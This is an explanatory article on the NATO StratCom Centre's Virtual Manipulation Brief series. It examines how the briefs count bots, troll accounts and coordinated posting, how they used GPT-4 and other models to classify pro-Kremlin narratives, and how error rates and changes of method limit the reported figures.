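# The NATO StratCom Centre's Virtual Manipulation Brief and its AI-assisted monitoring of hostile messaging

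## The Centre and the Virtual Manipulation Brief series

The Virtual Manipulation Brief is a series of short reports on how pro-Kremlin and other hostile accounts spread messages about NATO and the war in Ukraine on social media. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, Latvia (NATO StratCom COE, or simply the Centre) launched it in October 2022. Each issue, or brief, is identified by year and number, so 2023/1 is the first issue of 2023. The series contains easily quoted figures, such as the percentage of posts about NATO that come from bots or the number of views a Kremlin talking point received. From 2023, its analysts also used large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can classify and write posts, to sort and summarise posts, and looked for signs that propagandists were using such systems too.

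News coverage can obscure the source of figures like these. In September 2017 bne IntelliNews covered the brief's forerunner, NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling* (2017), in *Russian "bots" dominate Twitter discourse on Nato presence in Eastern Europe* (2017). The article credited the findings to "the alliance", although the report was not, strictly speaking, by the alliance. It also described English-language bots as "traceable to Moscow" and responsible for about a quarter of messages. *Robotrolling* traced no English-language bots to Moscow. It put bots at about a quarter of the English-language accounts and 46 per cent of the messages, and described most bot activity as apolitical spam.

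### What kind of body the Centre is

A NATO centre of excellence is a specialist body that one or more countries set up and offer to the alliance. According to NATO (2024), a centre seeking accreditation must cost NATO nothing, follow NATO procedures and doctrine, and duplicate nothing that NATO already has. It must also show expertise in four areas: education and training, analysis and lessons learned, the development of new concepts, and doctrine and standards. These conditions apply to the institution and do not involve NATO checking the figures in a particular publication.

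The Riga centre began work in January 2014. Estonia, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom signed its founding memorandums that July, and NATO accredited it on 1 September. NATO StratCom COE describes itself as an international military organisation that is outside the NATO command structure, is not subordinate to any other NATO entity and therefore does not speak for NATO. Its mission is to help the alliance, its members and its partners improve their strategic communications, meaning the planned use of communication to support political and military aims. The 2023 and 2024 briefs carry a broader disclaimer, which says that their contents do not represent the opinions or policies of NATO or the Centre.

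The sponsoring countries staff the Centre and pay for it. By 2026, nine more countries had joined the seven founders, including the United States, Canada, Finland and Sweden. Belgium also announced its accession, as The Brussels Times reported in *Belgium joins NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga*. Each participating country has one vote on a steering committee, which approves the programme of work and the budget. Latvia appoints the chair, currently an official of its defence ministry, according to NATO StratCom COE. The Centre is therefore independent of NATO's commanders but answers to the participating governments. Most of them belong to NATO, and they have a strong interest in countering the messages the Centre studies. That interest is a good reason to look closely at how the Centre's analysts count bots, though it does not make their counts wrong.

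### From Robotrolling to the brief

The series grew out of Robotrolling, a narrower quarterly on automation in social media that the Centre started in spring 2017, as Western troops were arriving in the Baltic states. For the first issue, Rolf Fredheim, who later wrote most of the early briefs, collected 32,000 tweets from March to August 2017 that mentioned NATO together with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania or Poland. He estimated that automated accounts made up 70 per cent of active users tweeting in Russian and wrote about 84 per cent of the Russian-language messages.

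Fredheim noted limitations that still matter for the later series. Many news outlets and institutions automatically post links to their own stories, and his method counted their accounts as bots. The sample covered posts about military activity in one region, so the results could not be generalised to Twitter as a whole or to other platforms.

The first 2018 issue of NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling* expanded the project, using thirty times more data and adding VKontakte (VK), a Russian network modelled on Facebook, as a control. It also described a marked rise in organised trolling by people behind fake accounts. By 2020, the analysts were tracking these people as well as bots (NATO StratCom COE, *Robotrolling*, 2020).

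The last Robotrolling issue dealt with the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. When the Centre relaunched the series that October under its present name, it kept the subject of NATO in the Baltics and Poland and added two more, what Russia says about the alliance in general and online campaigns against Ukraine. The Centre presents this as an expansion of Robotrolling's remit, and each of the first four briefs still has a chart near the front showing the share of automated posts by platform and language.

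The Centre also uses the name "Virtual Manipulation" for a yearly experiment on whether social media companies detect and remove fake engagement sold by commercial suppliers, so the Brief and the experiment can be confused. The experiment does not measure how much manipulation the Kremlin carries out. Small Wars Journal's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) announced the sixth edition of the experiment, which came out on 30 January 2026.

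### The issues and who made them

Fredheim wrote the first brief, NATO StratCom COE's *Russia's Struggle to Circumvent Sanctions and Communicate Its War Against Ukraine* (2022), with Martha Stolze. He wrote the next two alone, and both were prepared through a contractor called Markolo Research. *Generative AI and Its Implications for Social Media Analysis* (Fredheim, 2023) covers language models, and *Verified Propagandists and the Hamas-Israel War* (Fredheim, 2023) covers paid verification on X, formerly Twitter. A different contractor, Osavul, prepared NATO StratCom COE's *Hijacking Reality* (2024). The most recent issue, *Virtual Manipulation Brief 2025*, is credited to Centre staff. For it, Bergmanis-Korats, Vecmanis and colleagues (2025) completely rebuilt the collection and processing of data.

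| Issue | Published (period covered) | Author or contractor | Platforms | Volume of data | New use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/1 | October 2022 (February–August 2022) | Fredheim and Stolze | Twitter, VK; Telegram in a case study | 800,000 Russian-language tweets in the first three months of the war, 200,000 in the next three | None reported |
| 2023/1 | June 2023 (September 2022–April 2023) | Fredheim, Markolo Research | Twitter, VK | 540,000 Russian-language tweets; 650,000 posts in the AI trial | GPT-4 rates narratives for relevance and hostility |
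| 2023/2 | December 2023 (May–October 2023) | Fredheim, Markolo Research | X, VK | No total; 34,500 tweets in a study of 117 accounts | Daily summaries by AI; a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classifier; trials of image analysis |
| 2024/1 | June 2024 (November 2023–9 May 2024) | Osavul | Telegram, Facebook, X, TikTok, YouTube, VK | 1,911,556 messages | Osavul's own model groups messages by theme |
| 2025/1 | 2025 | Centre staff; Osavul credited on the back page | Ten platforms | About 11 million posts and comments | AI writes about 15 per cent of the code for collection and analysis |

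The data volumes are not directly comparable. The first two entries count tweets in one language that mention NATO, while the figure for 2024/1 combines languages and platforms. X, Telegram and Facebook supplied 96 per cent of the 2024/1 messages, and TikTok supplied 0.06 per cent, or little more than a thousand. Osavul's analysts put the average intake at about 200,000 messages a month, which would make some 1.3 million over a little more than six months. The stated total is 1.9 million, and the difference is unexplained.

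Much of this unevenness arises because the Centre contracts out the work. In a call for bids for the continuing brief, it sought an outside supplier to collect and process the data, do the research and compile the reports. When the supplier changes, the tools change too, which affects what the analysts can see.

The conflict of interest is clearest in the 2024 issue. Osavul sells a platform for monitoring hostile messaging, and it used that platform to find the messages, group them and identify coordinated accounts. The opening pages describe the product in terms close to advertising. Osavul knows its tool well, but it also benefits if readers conclude that the threat is large and that the product detects it. The tool is proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis.

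The credits for 2025/1 do not make clear how much of the work Osavul did. The back page still names the company as the preparer, but the first author is Gundars Bergmanis-Korats, a project manager on the earlier Osavul issue. The other listed authors are Raitis Ralfs Vecmanis and Marija Isupova, whom the 2024 issue had listed as a contributor. A library record adds a fourth author, Kensho Sakurai, whom the document does not credit.

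Bergmanis-Korats and colleagues describe their redesign as an expansion from two platforms to ten, although the previous issue had covered six. The two are probably X and VK, the only platforms for which the earlier briefs had regularly published the share of posts that were automated. The redesign also set a new baseline, so the new figures are not comparable with the older ones.

They expected the next issues to focus on increasingly autonomous AI systems. No 2026 issue seems to have appeared yet. In late November 2026, the front page of NATO StratCom COE's website listed six publications since May, none of them a Virtual Manipulation Brief. The Centre has continued to work on AI in other ways, including through a laboratory whose stated aims range from simulating audiences to protecting elections.

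### The terms the briefs rely on

An **automated account**, or bot, is an account whose activity suggests that a program is posting. Fredheim uses roughly this definition in 2023/2. It includes the word "suggests" because analysts outside the platform infer automation from behaviour. The most common type in the 2017 data was an account that copied headlines from online media and posted them, with or without a link. Such an account may belong to a propagandist, a spammer or the news outlet itself.

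The briefs use the term **troll account** differently from everyday speech. In 2023/1, Fredheim describes troll accounts as anonymous, highly political profiles with few followers and very high output, which post almost entirely in the comments under other people's posts. An account with no photograph and a dozen followers that replies to politicians about NATO all day would fit. In 2020, Robotrolling had defined trolls as coordinated, anonymous humans. The 2023 description doesn't require a human, and Fredheim thought language models might be writing some of the replies.

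**Coordinated inauthentic behaviour** means that accounts act together while misleading others about who they are or whether they are independent. In November 2023, for example, at least seven accounts posted the same text in Facebook comments, saying that NATO had kept expanding after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Osavul's analysts classed this as a coordinated inauthentic campaign. Identical wording is good evidence of a common source, although people also copy texts they agree with. The wording does not show who organised the posting.

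Analysts group posts under a **narrative**, a recurring claim or storyline. One narrative in 2024/1 is that NATO is weak. The analysts filed 127 messages under it about the breakdown of a British aircraft carrier due to lead NATO exercises, along with claims that Russian weapons outclass Western ones. The carrier did break down, so a post can belong to a hostile narrative and still be accurate.

**Reach** is the number of times a message was, or could have been, seen. For 2022/1, Fredheim and Stolze added up the views of posts mentioning NATO in pro-Kremlin groups on VK, and found more than 4 million on the day of the invasion alone. A user who scrolled past five of those posts counts five times. They seem to confuse views with people when they write that such messages reached 50 million "people" in March 2022, in a passage built on view counts. Neither the number of views nor the number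 of people reached shows whether the messages persuaded anyone.

The widest term is **foreign information manipulation and interference** (FIMI), the European Union's name for deceptive, coordinated influence activity by foreign actors. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reports on it regularly and named NATO among close to 200 organisations attacked in 2025 (EEAS, 2026). Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, described an example in March 2022 when she explained how RT was getting round Western sanctions. Her staff would open a YouTube channel without RT's branding, collect millions of views in three days, and open another once the first was shut down. A hostile post about NATO is not FIMI if a Russian citizen writes it sincerely and under their own name.

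The briefs apply these terms to three kinds of evidence: counts of automated and coordinated posting, machine classification of message content together with studies of how widely the messages spread, and observed cases of AI-generated content in pro-Kremlin messaging.

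## Counting automated accounts and coordinated posting

From 2017 to 2024, the Centre's analysts regularly published the share of posts about NATO that came from automated accounts. Later issues added counts of troll accounts, coordinated groups and, in 2025, coordinated bursts of posting. The analysts make all these counts from outside the platforms, where they can see what an account posts and when, and how closely it resembles other accounts, but not who logs in to it.

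### How the analysts detect automation

To calculate the share of automated posts, Fredheim used keywords to collect posts that mentioned NATO together with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania or Poland. An algorithm classified which of the accounts behind them were predominantly automated, and he divided the number of posts from those accounts by the total. A post from such an account therefore counts as automated even if someone typed it by hand.

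Fredheim published few details of what the algorithm looked for. In NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 1/2017* (2017), he described dozens of almost identical Russian-language accounts, many created in 2011 or 2012, tweeting the same text at the same moment. According to NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling FAQ* (2017), the analysts were counting "bot-like activity", meaning anything a computer could have done. They included copying and pasting by either a person or a program because they regarded both as deception. That choice is defensible for accounts that pose as independent citizens, but it fits badly with a newspaper that openly posts its own headlines by machine.

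Real people can also automate their posts. NATO StratCom COE's first brief gave the example of RT's head, Margarita Simonyan, whose posts might appear on Telegram at 15.45, on VK at 15.46, on Facebook at 15.47 and on Twitter at 15.50. Fredheim and Stolze inferred from the intervals and the regular formatting that software was copying her Telegram posts to the other platforms. The practice helped RT material get past Twitter's restrictions, but nobody was pretending to be Simonyan.

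For the 2024 issue, the contractor Osavul collected comments in bulk and looked for groups of similar messages from different accounts, according to NATO StratCom COE's methodology note. It then checked whether the accounts had abnormal posting patterns, shared many suspicious comments or acted as part of a network. For example, if thirty accounts left nearly the same remark about NATO under news stories, all thirty would be suspects. An account that did this once and otherwise wrote about football would probably be dropped, while one that posted every few minutes and appeared in several such groups would remain a suspect. Osavul published no thresholds for how similar the messages or how abnormal the posting patterns had to be.

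In 2025, Bergmanis-Korats and colleagues put more weight on timing. They looked for bursts of posts with similar meaning and for accounts that post around the clock, which suggests automation because people need sleep. They also measured time to action, the delay between a post's appearance and another account's reaction to it. Replies that repeatedly arrive within seconds suggest a program is monitoring new posts. Each signal can also have an innocent explanation. For example, a newsroom working in shifts can post around the clock, and a keen follower with notifications switched on can reply very quickly.

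### What share of posts was automated

Automated accounts wrote 84 per cent of the Russian-language messages in the first Robotrolling sample and 55 per cent by the winter of 2017–18. In NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 1/2018* (2018), Fredheim asked whether this drop was due to Twitter removing bots or to a quieter news period. He used VK as a control, reasoning that it was under less pressure to tackle bots. Posts about NATO on VK held steady at about 1,300 a week and human posts on Twitter at about 1,750, while bot posts on Twitter kept falling. He concluded that Twitter's changes were the better explanation, though the test was weakened because he had not yet separated bots from humans on VK.

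The automated share includes activity that is not the Kremlin's. NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2/2018* (Fredheim, 2018) reported Russian-language bots spreading Ukrainian news stories in favour of Ukraine joining NATO.

Bots' share of tweets can rise even when they post less. In summer 2020, NATO StratCom COE (2020) found that bots' share of Russian-language tweets had risen from 34 to 38 per cent, although the number of bot tweets had fallen by 5 per cent, because the total number of Russian-language tweets had fallen by 16 per cent. The opposite happened before the 2022 invasion. NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 1/2022* (2022) reported more than 2,000 English-language bots, almost triple the previous figure, but the automated share of English-language messages fell from 13 to 12 per cent because the total number of English-language tweets had quadrupled, from 11,300 to 45,000.

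| Period | Issue | Twitter/X, Russian (%) | Twitter/X, English (%) | VK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar–Aug 2017 | Robotrolling 1/2017 | 84 | 46 | – |
| Aug–Oct 2017 | Implied by Robotrolling 1/2018 | about 70 | about 51 | – |
| Nov 2017–Jan 2018 | Robotrolling 1/2018 | 55 | 31 | – |
| Feb–Apr 2018 | Robotrolling 2/2018 | 54 | 21 | – |
| Summer 2020 | Robotrolling 3/2020 | 38 | – | 41 |
| Feb–Jul 2021 | Robotrolling 1/2022 | 36 | 13 | – |
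| Aug 2021–Feb 2022 | Robotrolling 1/2022 | 30 | 12 | 15 |
| First three months of the war | Brief 2022/1 | 18 | 5.5 | – |
| Jun–Aug 2022 | Brief 2022/1 | 22 | 9 | – |
| Sep 2022–Apr 2023 | Brief 2023/1 | 24 | 12 | 37 |
| May–Oct 2023 | Brief 2023/2 | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Nov 2023–May 2024 | Brief 2024/1 | 15 | 7 | 38 |

The bot share probably fell at the start of the war mainly because the invasion brought many ordinary users into the conversation. Fredheim and Stolze attribute its rise that summer to those users losing interest.

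The VK column needs even more care because, from 2023/1, Fredheim left out posts on group pages, which make up about half of all VK posts. The jump from 15 to 37 per cent is therefore at least partly due to a change of definition. In 2023/2, Fredheim gave the VK share as 36 per cent, down one point, but in the next paragraph wrote that "the proportion of bot activity" on VK had risen from 11 to 14 per cent. He does not explain the lower figures, but they may include the group pages, which would roughly halve the share.

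### Why the 2024 fall is not a trend

In the last row of the table, the automated share on X is more than a third lower in both languages than about half a year earlier, but the figures are not directly comparable. Osavul had taken over from Markolo Research, and NATO StratCom COE acknowledged in a footnote that data collection and bot detection had both changed. Earlier issues had counted posts, while this one included reposts and comments in the same count. The topic also seems to have widened, from NATO in the Baltics and Poland to NATO in general.

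The net effect of these changes is unclear. Including reposts could lower the bot share, because ordinary users repost a great deal, or raise it, because many bots do little except repost. A method that starts from similar comments may also miss lone accounts that paste headlines all day, which were the most common type of bot in 2017. The footnote's warning of "minor variations" from earlier periods is too mild for a fall from 24 to 15 per cent, and the chart still put the old and new figures side by side. On VK the share rose by two percentage points under the same changes. There may have been a real decline on X, but Osavul would have had to run the old and new methods on the same posts to find out, and the brief reports no such comparison.

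In October 2026, a claim spread online that Ukrainian strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots that supported Germany's AfD, the MAGA movement and Reform UK. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by the analytics firm Graphika, reported no notable decline. In *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'* (Combs, 2026), experts said that people had begun to see what they wanted to see in the data.

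### The rise in troll accounts

Fredheim thought the bigger change in 2023/1 was in troll accounts, the anonymous and very active profiles that mostly reply to other people's posts. They wrote roughly 1 per cent of Russian-language posts mentioning NATO at the start of the war, but 10 per cent in November 2022 and again in March and April 2023. Fredheim suggested that either Twitter's moderation had weakened under Elon Musk or language models were now writing replies that suited their context, but he could not tell which.

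The dates slightly favour moderation as the explanation for the first peak, in November 2022. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October, just before the peak. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November, when the peak was almost over, although developers could already use earlier models. For the following spring, when GPT-4 had just come out, the timing fits either explanation.

The 1 per cent starting point was also unusually low and dates from the first weeks of the war, when Twitter was suspending prominent pro-Kremlin troll accounts. Both peaks coincided with major news about NATO, first a stray missile landing in Poland and then Finland's accession. News alone can increase posting by anonymous accounts. NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 3/2018* (2018) attributed 44 per cent of English-language messages during President Trump's July 2018 trip to Europe to anonymous accounts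 run by people, against an average of 25 per cent. Fredheim's definition of a troll account does not require the account to be fake, so some of the accounts in the 10 per cent may belong to angry people with a lot of time.

### Coordinated groups

The 2024 issue moved the focus from single accounts to groups. Osavul's analysts searched their database for accounts with similar NATO-related content and behaviour, then calculated what they called "metrics and proofs of coordination" for each candidate group. They found 17 coordinated groups spanning 344 sources, a term that covers websites as well as accounts. Judging by the percentages NATO StratCom COE published, nine groups were active on Telegram, two on X and six on more than one platform. About two thirds were in Russian and the rest in English, French or Finnish.

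The groups differ greatly in size. One automated network of 130 Telegram channels and 13 websites accounts for two fifths of the sources. Three English-language groups, with 46 Telegram channels in total, impersonated American politicians and celebrities such as Ron DeSantis and Mel Gibson. These channels had 438,492 subscribers altogether, with people counted once for each channel they followed.

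These three groups are the clearest cases of deception in the set. Some of the channels worked Telegram's "fake" label into their own names so that it looked like part of the title. The groups' purpose is much less clear. The largest drew in readers with right-wing political content and then tried to scam them out of money. Osavul's analysts hypothesised that all three could be used to influence the coming American election but showed no link to a state, and the groups rarely mentioned NATO.

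Impersonation matters because coordination alone does not make a group inauthentic. Meta's *Q1 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024) defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as an operation in which fake accounts are central. The 2024 brief defines its coordinated groups only as actors that distribute messages in a coordinated manner. A party's local branches sharing a leaflet from their own accounts on the same morning would fit the brief's definition but not Meta's.

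### The bursts of 2025

Bergmanis-Korats and colleagues found signs of coordination in 7.9 per cent of the interactions they examined. After a classifier had assigned posts an alignment, they counted 1,924 pro-Kremlin bursts and 902 pro-Western ones. Of these, 1,128 pro-Kremlin and 350 pro-Western bursts crossed from one platform to another.

Pro-Kremlin accounts produced 2.1 times as many bursts as the other side, but we need the total number of posts on each side to tell whether they coordinate at a higher rate. If they posted 2.1 times as much about these subjects, equal rates of coordination would produce exactly this ratio. If they posted less than the other side, their rate of coordination would be more than 2.1 times as high.

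The cross-platform figures are more reliable because they can be compared without the totals. About 59 per cent of pro-Kremlin bursts crossed platforms, against 39 per cent of pro-Western ones, so the two sides do seem to distribute their material differently. The reason might be central direction, or it might be the habit, already visible in Simonyan's posts in 2022, of posting on Telegram and letting software copy everything to other platforms. In her case, one person posting under her own name produced four copies of a message within five minutes, which looks very much like a cross-platform burst.

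Academic researchers who look for coordination have had the same difficulty. *Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram and Reddit During Political Turbulence* (2026), a study of global news channels' coverage of Venezuela, flagged near-identical messages that different channels posted within the same hourly or daily window. The study treats these matches only as candidates for coordination, since newsrooms reporting the same event at the same time can publish similar text independently. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) concluded that its similarity measures probably picked up a significant proportion of organic activity on TikTok, which encourages users to imitate one another. Fans and campaigners also post together, often deliberately and openly.

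One remedy is to require more than a single coincidence. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes the usual three-stage procedure. Researchers extract traces of behaviour, such as the texts an account posts, link accounts that share them, and then remove the weak links so that only tight clusters remain. Similar text that recurs between the same accounts is stronger evidence than a burst, which is a single event. Another remedy is to add a second kind of trace. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) describes a study of the 2024 American election that compared both wording and shared links across Facebook, X and Telegram.

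DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, lists six indicators of a botnet and warns that no single one is sufficient. The team's analysts want at least three before they call a network a botnet. NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026) has since set a similar standard for the Centre's own work. It combines behavioural, technical and contextual evidence, with shared digital infrastructure as an example of the technical kind, and attaches a level of confidence to the result. By that standard, a burst is behavioural evidence and needs support from the other two kinds before anyone can say who was responsible.

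European public broadcasters examined at least 17.5 million comments on their own Facebook and Instagram accounts. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports political campaigns and bot-driven hate speech among them, alongside commercial spam. Iran was the topic that attracted the most coordinated inauthentic activity.

### What error rates would do to the figures

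Any detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the proportion of truly coordinated interactions that it catches, and its specificity is the proportion of ordinary interactions that it correctly leaves alone. The share it reports is made up of correct catches and false alarms:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists use when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

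true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Bergmanis-Korats and colleagues gave no error rates for the 7.9 per cent, so the ones here are illustrative. If sensitivity is 90 per cent and specificity is 99 per cent, the true share is 0.069 / 0.89, or about 7.8 per cent, close to the published figure. If sensitivity is the same but specificity is 95 per cent, the true share is 0.029 / 0.85, or about 3.4 per cent.

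The drop is this large because ordinary interactions far outnumber coordinated ones, so even a detector that is right about 95 per cent of ordinary interactions raises many false alarms. Out of 1,000 interactions, 34 would be truly coordinated, and the detector would catch 31 of them. It would also flag 5 per cent of the other 966, which is 48. Most of the 79 interactions it reports would therefore be false alarms. At a specificity of 92.1 per cent, false alarms alone could produce the whole 7.9 per cent.

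An imperfect bot detector can still give a good estimate of the total if its false alarms balance its misses. Pew Research Center defended its study of Twitter bots on these grounds. Its researchers had set their threshold to estimate the overall role of bots, and said they might have chosen another method to judge individual accounts. They also noted that news organisations' accounts can behave like bots. To set a threshold this way, analysts need a sample of accounts they already know to be automated or human.

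Such a sample is even harder to get for coordination, because outsiders rarely learn for certain who was working together. *TeleTwin* (2026) tries to solve this with a simulated version of Telegram in which the researchers know which channels are coordinating. Among other things, it aims to measure how much coordination can be detected by comparing the meaning of posts after they have been paraphrased and translated. This matters for the bursts of 2025, which were also identified by similar meaning. It is becoming more important because language models make it easy to avoid the identical wording that exposed the bots of 2017.

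## Classifying messages with language models and measuring their reach

Counts of bots and bursts describe how accounts behave, but finding out what the accounts were writing about NATO requires reading their posts. By 2023 there were far too many for a small team to read, so Fredheim tried using OpenAI's GPT-4 to do much of the reading.

### The GPT-4 trial

The trial in 2023/1 covered 650,000 posts. Fredheim first sorted them into narratives, then sent the most common narratives to GPT-4 in nearly 3,000 requests, which cost $130 in total. He asked the model to judge how relevant each narrative was to European, NATO and Russian politics and security, to name the antagonist, and to rate sentiment towards NATO, Russia, Ukraine and "the West". He counted a narrative as hostile if its sentiment towards NATO was −5 or lower on a scale from −10 to 10.

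That works out at 2 cents per hundred posts. The cost was so low because GPT-4 rated narratives, and each post inherited its narrative's rating. Each request covered more than 200 posts on average. Fredheim's summary describes GPT-4 as classifying 650,000 posts, which makes it sound as if the model read them more closely than it did.

Older sentiment tools count negative words. They work badly for a military alliance like NATO, because posts about it are full of words like "war", "fight" and "guns" whether or not the author supports it. A word count would rate a post thanking NATO for the guns that help Ukraine fight the war as very negative, although its author admires NATO. Asking about the attitude to a named entity avoids this mistake and allows the same post to be rated favourable to NATO and unfavourable to Russia. The relevance ratings also let Fredheim exclude posts on side topics,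 such as NATO allies' aid to Turkey after the February 2023 earthquakes.

Fredheim admits that the tool is "relatively blunt". His example is the narrative "Finns celebrating that the country joined NATO". The tool scores posts about it as favourable to the alliance whether they applaud the Finns or jeer at them.

### What drew hostility

President Putin's September 2022 speech announcing mobilisation, which he justified by citing threats from NATO, drew more hostile messaging about the alliance than any other event. Finland's accession on 4 April 2023 caused a spike in posts but little criticism, despite earlier threats from Russian elites. Even then, hostile messages about weapons deliveries to Ukraine outnumbered those attacking Finland's decision. Other common claims were that the West had never sincerely tried to end the war in Donbas and that Western populations were protesting against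 NATO.

The coarseness of GPT-4's ratings matters a good deal for the Finnish result. If Russian users were jeering at the celebrating Finns, GPT-4 would have rated the narrative as favourable and missed their hostility. Reading a few hundred of the April posts by hand would show whether this happened, but Fredheim reports no such check.

The antagonist ratings have a similar problem. They placed Russian-language Twitter closer to English-language Twitter than to VK, with a large volume of material apparently hostile to Russia's war effort. As Fredheim points out, some of it came from Ukrainians and other critics of the war, but some came from Russian military bloggers who thought the Kremlin had mobilised too slowly and was not ruthless enough. Readers who saw only the chart could easily mistake these bloggers for opponents of the war.

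### From daily summaries to alignment labels

For 2023/2, Fredheim used AI to summarise each day's top-performing posts, condense those summaries into a daily digest for each language and platform, and then combine the digests into an overview of six months.

According to the overview, English-language posts on X focused on NATO's commitments and the American role, while Russian-language posts more often accused NATO of aggression. On 10 August 2023, for example, English speakers were discussing Poland's deployment of 10,000 troops to its border with Belarus, while Russia's defence minister was accusing NATO, in Russian, of massing 360,000 soldiers in Eastern Europe. Posts on VK were harsher than Russian-language posts on X, which Fredheim attributes to VK's longer posts and the near absence of Ukrainians on the platform.

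He considered this method faster and more impartial than a human reading. The speed is obvious, but he offers no test of the impartiality, and a model that condenses text three times could leave out something important each time. The overview also starts with the top-performing posts, so it describes popular messages, which may not be typical. Some of its conclusions go beyond what the posts can show. For instance, it describes messages about Russian resilience as "designed to foster national pride", but the text of a post is weak evidence of its author's intent.

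The same issue used a custom classifier for posts about the Hamas-Israel war. Fredheim found that 62 per cent of Russian-language posts from pro-Kremlin accounts were anti-Israeli on 7–10 October 2023, and about 80 per cent from 11 October. His chart leaves out the classifier's category for broadly factual posts, so it is unclear whether the percentages count those posts in the total.

In the 2025/1 brief, Bergmanis-Korats and colleagues labelled posts by alignment, meaning how far each supports or opposes the Kremlin's position. This covers more than hostility to NATO, since a post attacking Ukraine can be Kremlin-aligned without mentioning NATO. They counted 74,772 reposts among the strongly Kremlin-aligned items and reported that these made up 58.9 per cent of such items. That implies about 127,000 strongly Kremlin-aligned items in total, or a little over 1 per cent of the 11 million posts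 and comments in the data.

As with the coordination figures, false alarms alone could produce a share that small if the classifier mislabeled slightly more than 1 in 100 ordinary posts.

The Virtual Manipulation Brief found that Russian actors were exploiting the new US administration's policies to step up their attacks on Ukraine, the EU and NATO. Chinese messaging about NATO promoted China's strength and portrayed the United States as weak, corrupt and aggressive, while Russian messaging was more emotional and defamatory. X had the most posts, but YouTube and Telegram had greater engagement and reach, so the number of posts on a platform is a poor guide to how many people see them.

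At least one copy of 2025/1 gets some basic dates wrong. It places NATO's Vilnius summit and Finland's accession in July 2024, although both happened in 2023, and it calls February 2025 the two-year mark of the full-scale war, which was then three years old. The Centre's web page for the issue has no correction notice. The library record with the extra author suggests that there may be other versions, which may not have these errors. The errors do not directly affect the post counts, but anyone using the brief to link a rise in posting to an event should check its date first.

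### How often the labels are right

None of the briefs reports how often the models agree with human coders. The closest is 2023/2, in which Fredheim checked by hand that the accounts his classifier had picked out were pro-Kremlin, but did not say how many it had got wrong.

The Centre has since tested language models on similar work. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Vaškevičius and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Gaps*, collected about 1,000 texts each in English, Lithuanian and Russian from Lithuanian news outlets and social media comments. Three trained annotators per language marked whether each text favoured, opposed or took no position on Ukraine, Russia, NATO, the United States and China, and discussed the cases where they disagreed. The researchers then compared the models' labels with the annotators' using a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share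 of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

The best score was 0.760 in English and 0.695 in Russian, which Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues translate into roughly one error in four and one in three, respectively.

The gap between the languages is less certain than they suggest, because the Russian score's margin of ±0.138 is wide enough to include the English score. They also warn that a team processing 1,000 posts a day would make over 300 more errors in Russian than in English. Their scores imply a difference of about 65, and 300 is closer to the total number of Russian errors.

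We can't apply these error rates directly to the briefs, which used different models and texts, but the test helps compare the briefs' methods. GPT-4.1, a later model than the one Fredheim used, did worse with instructions alone than much smaller models that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples. This favours the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in 2023/2 over the 2023/1 trial, which relied on instructions. Newer models may well do better than any of these.

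The cut-off at −5 may also cause hostile messages to be undercounted. *Populism Meets AI* (2025) tested how well several models could grade populism in 12 political speeches that human coders had already scored. The strongest models came close to the human scores, but most models scored the least populist speeches too high and the most populist too low. If GPT-4 did the same with sentiment towards NATO, it might give −4 to a narrative that a person would rate −6, and the narrative would be left out of the hostile count. The models did put the types of speech in the same order as the human coders. By analogy, Fredheim's comparison of one event with another is probably more reliable than his total for hostile messages.

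Models can also misidentify who is doing what. *AI in Support of StratCom* (Barbu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on news articles about damage to undersea infrastructure in the Baltic, asking them to pick out the main actors, events and places. GPT-4 sometimes listed Russia as a location when it should have been an actor, which is worrying because the 2023/1 brief used GPT-4 to name the antagonist. The human evaluators checked importance scores that the models had already assigned instead of first assigning their own, which may have made them too lenient.

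Bergmanis-Korats, the first author of 2025/1, also co-wrote the 2026 test. The test's first recommendation is that organisations audit their tools in each language against labelled samples. Publishing such an audit of the alignment classifier would improve the brief's credibility more than adding another platform would.

### Is hostility to NATO manipulation?

A hostility score measures only the position a post takes, so even a perfect classifier could not distinguish a sincere critic of NATO from a paid propagandist.

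Critics of the Centre think this confusion is built into the whole field. Rahtz and Zetsche (2021), in *Rhetoric and Reality of Disinformation in the European Union*, list the Centre among the NATO think tanks they accuse of inflating foreign threats. They wrote the study for the Left group in the European Parliament. In the foreword, the group's members argue that mainstream politicians treat criticism of EU foreign policy as illegitimate whenever it resembles an adversary's, so support for neutrality or diplomacy looks like help for a foreign power. They add that most allegations of interference are hard to prove or disprove.

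The Left group also has an interest in the question, since it opposes much of what NATO does. The study predates the full-scale invasion, and its statement that Russian interference in EU affairs "remains unsubstantiated" soon looked wrong. Within a year, RT's head was openly describing how her staff got round sanctions. The point about sincere opinion is still valid, because some people would have the same views if RT did not exist.

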